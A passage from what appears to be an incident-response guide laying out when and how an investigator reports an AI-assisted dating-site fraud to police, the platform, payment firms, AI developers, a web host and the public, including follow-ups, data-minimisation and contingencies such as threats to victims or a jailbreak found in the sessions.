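| Monday morning | Police or fraud-reporting center | A summary of the fraud and the hacked server, the accounts receiving money, the AI developers' names and the session times | The victims' file, until an officer arranges a secure transfer |
| Tuesday morning at the latest | Dating platform | Fake account names, patterns that reveal others, the victims' usernames | Private messages, payment details, AI sessions |
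| The same time | Payment firms | Receiving accounts, dates and amounts | Private messages, source code, AI sessions |
| The same time | Developer of the model that writes the messages | Part of the API key, recent request times, the instructions given to the model | Victims' names and payment details |
| Tuesday afternoon | Developer of the coding assistant | Account and session identifiers, exact times, a few distinctive prompts | Victims' names and payment details |
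| Once the owner and the police have copies | Web host | The server's address and a request to isolate it without erasing it | Everything else |
| Once the platform has saved its records | The public | The scam's warning signs | Names, prompts, code and private messages |

The report should go to the police first because they may want the other warnings delayed, but they get at most one day to ask for this. If an officer says on Monday that the police don't object, the other messages should go out that afternoon.

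The investigator should report next to the platform, the payment firms and the developer of the model that writes the messages, because they can interrupt the scam now. The platform should save its records before the developer disables the key, so the investigator should give the developer the platform's contact details and suggest that the two agree on when to disable it.

The report to the coding assistant's developer can wait a few hours, because the tool is already built. It could begin: "One of your customers seems to have used your assistant to build a tool that defrauds people on a dating site. Please preserve the sessions listed below. The account may be stolen, so please check who was using it before you decide what to do."

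Each message should list the other organizations that have received a report, so they can work together. The list must leave out any suspicious activity report the bank has filed.

Any jailbreak in the sessions goes in a separate report to the affected developers, and to none of the other recipients in the table.

### When to follow up

The investigator should call the platform and the payment firms after one working day if they haven't replied, and consider the public warning a day after that.

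The developer of the model that writes the messages should also get a reminder after one working day. The investigator can reasonably wait a week before reminding the developer of the coding assistant if that developer has confirmed that it will preserve the records. Otherwise, the investigator should write again within two or three days and ask the police to make a formal request.

About two weeks later, it is worth asking the platform whether accounts with the same patterns have come back, because the builder may have another copy of the tool or another key. If they have, the new details should go to everyone who received the first report. The investigator can close the case when the platform has warned the victims, the police have the evidence and nobody has seen the tool running for some time. The bank should then delete any victims' data that it has no legal reason to keep.

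### What would change the order

Danger to a person would change the plan most. If the messages show that the builder is threatening to visit a victim or publish intimate photographs, the investigator should phone the police immediately and skip the one-day wait unless an officer asks for it. If nobody has used the tool yet, there are no victims to warn, so the investigator should contact the coding assistant's developer second, after the police, while the builder may still be working on the tool.

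If the messages come from an open-weight model, any company that rents the model to the builder takes the developer's place in the table. If the model runs on the hacked server, isolating the server would stop that copy, so the report should go to the web host as soon as the owner and the police have what they need. The report to the model's developer can come last.

If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the investigator should report it to each affected developer on the same day, and to CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI, before considering any bounty with a confidentiality agreement. This would not delay any of the warnings about the scam.

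If the developer does not reply, nobody else should wait for it. The investigator can ask the police to contact the developer, or look for another business that can cut off access, such as the maker of the product the builder used to access the model. If the developer has ignored two reminders and the model is still writing messages to victims, the investigator could say publicly that the developer has not responded.
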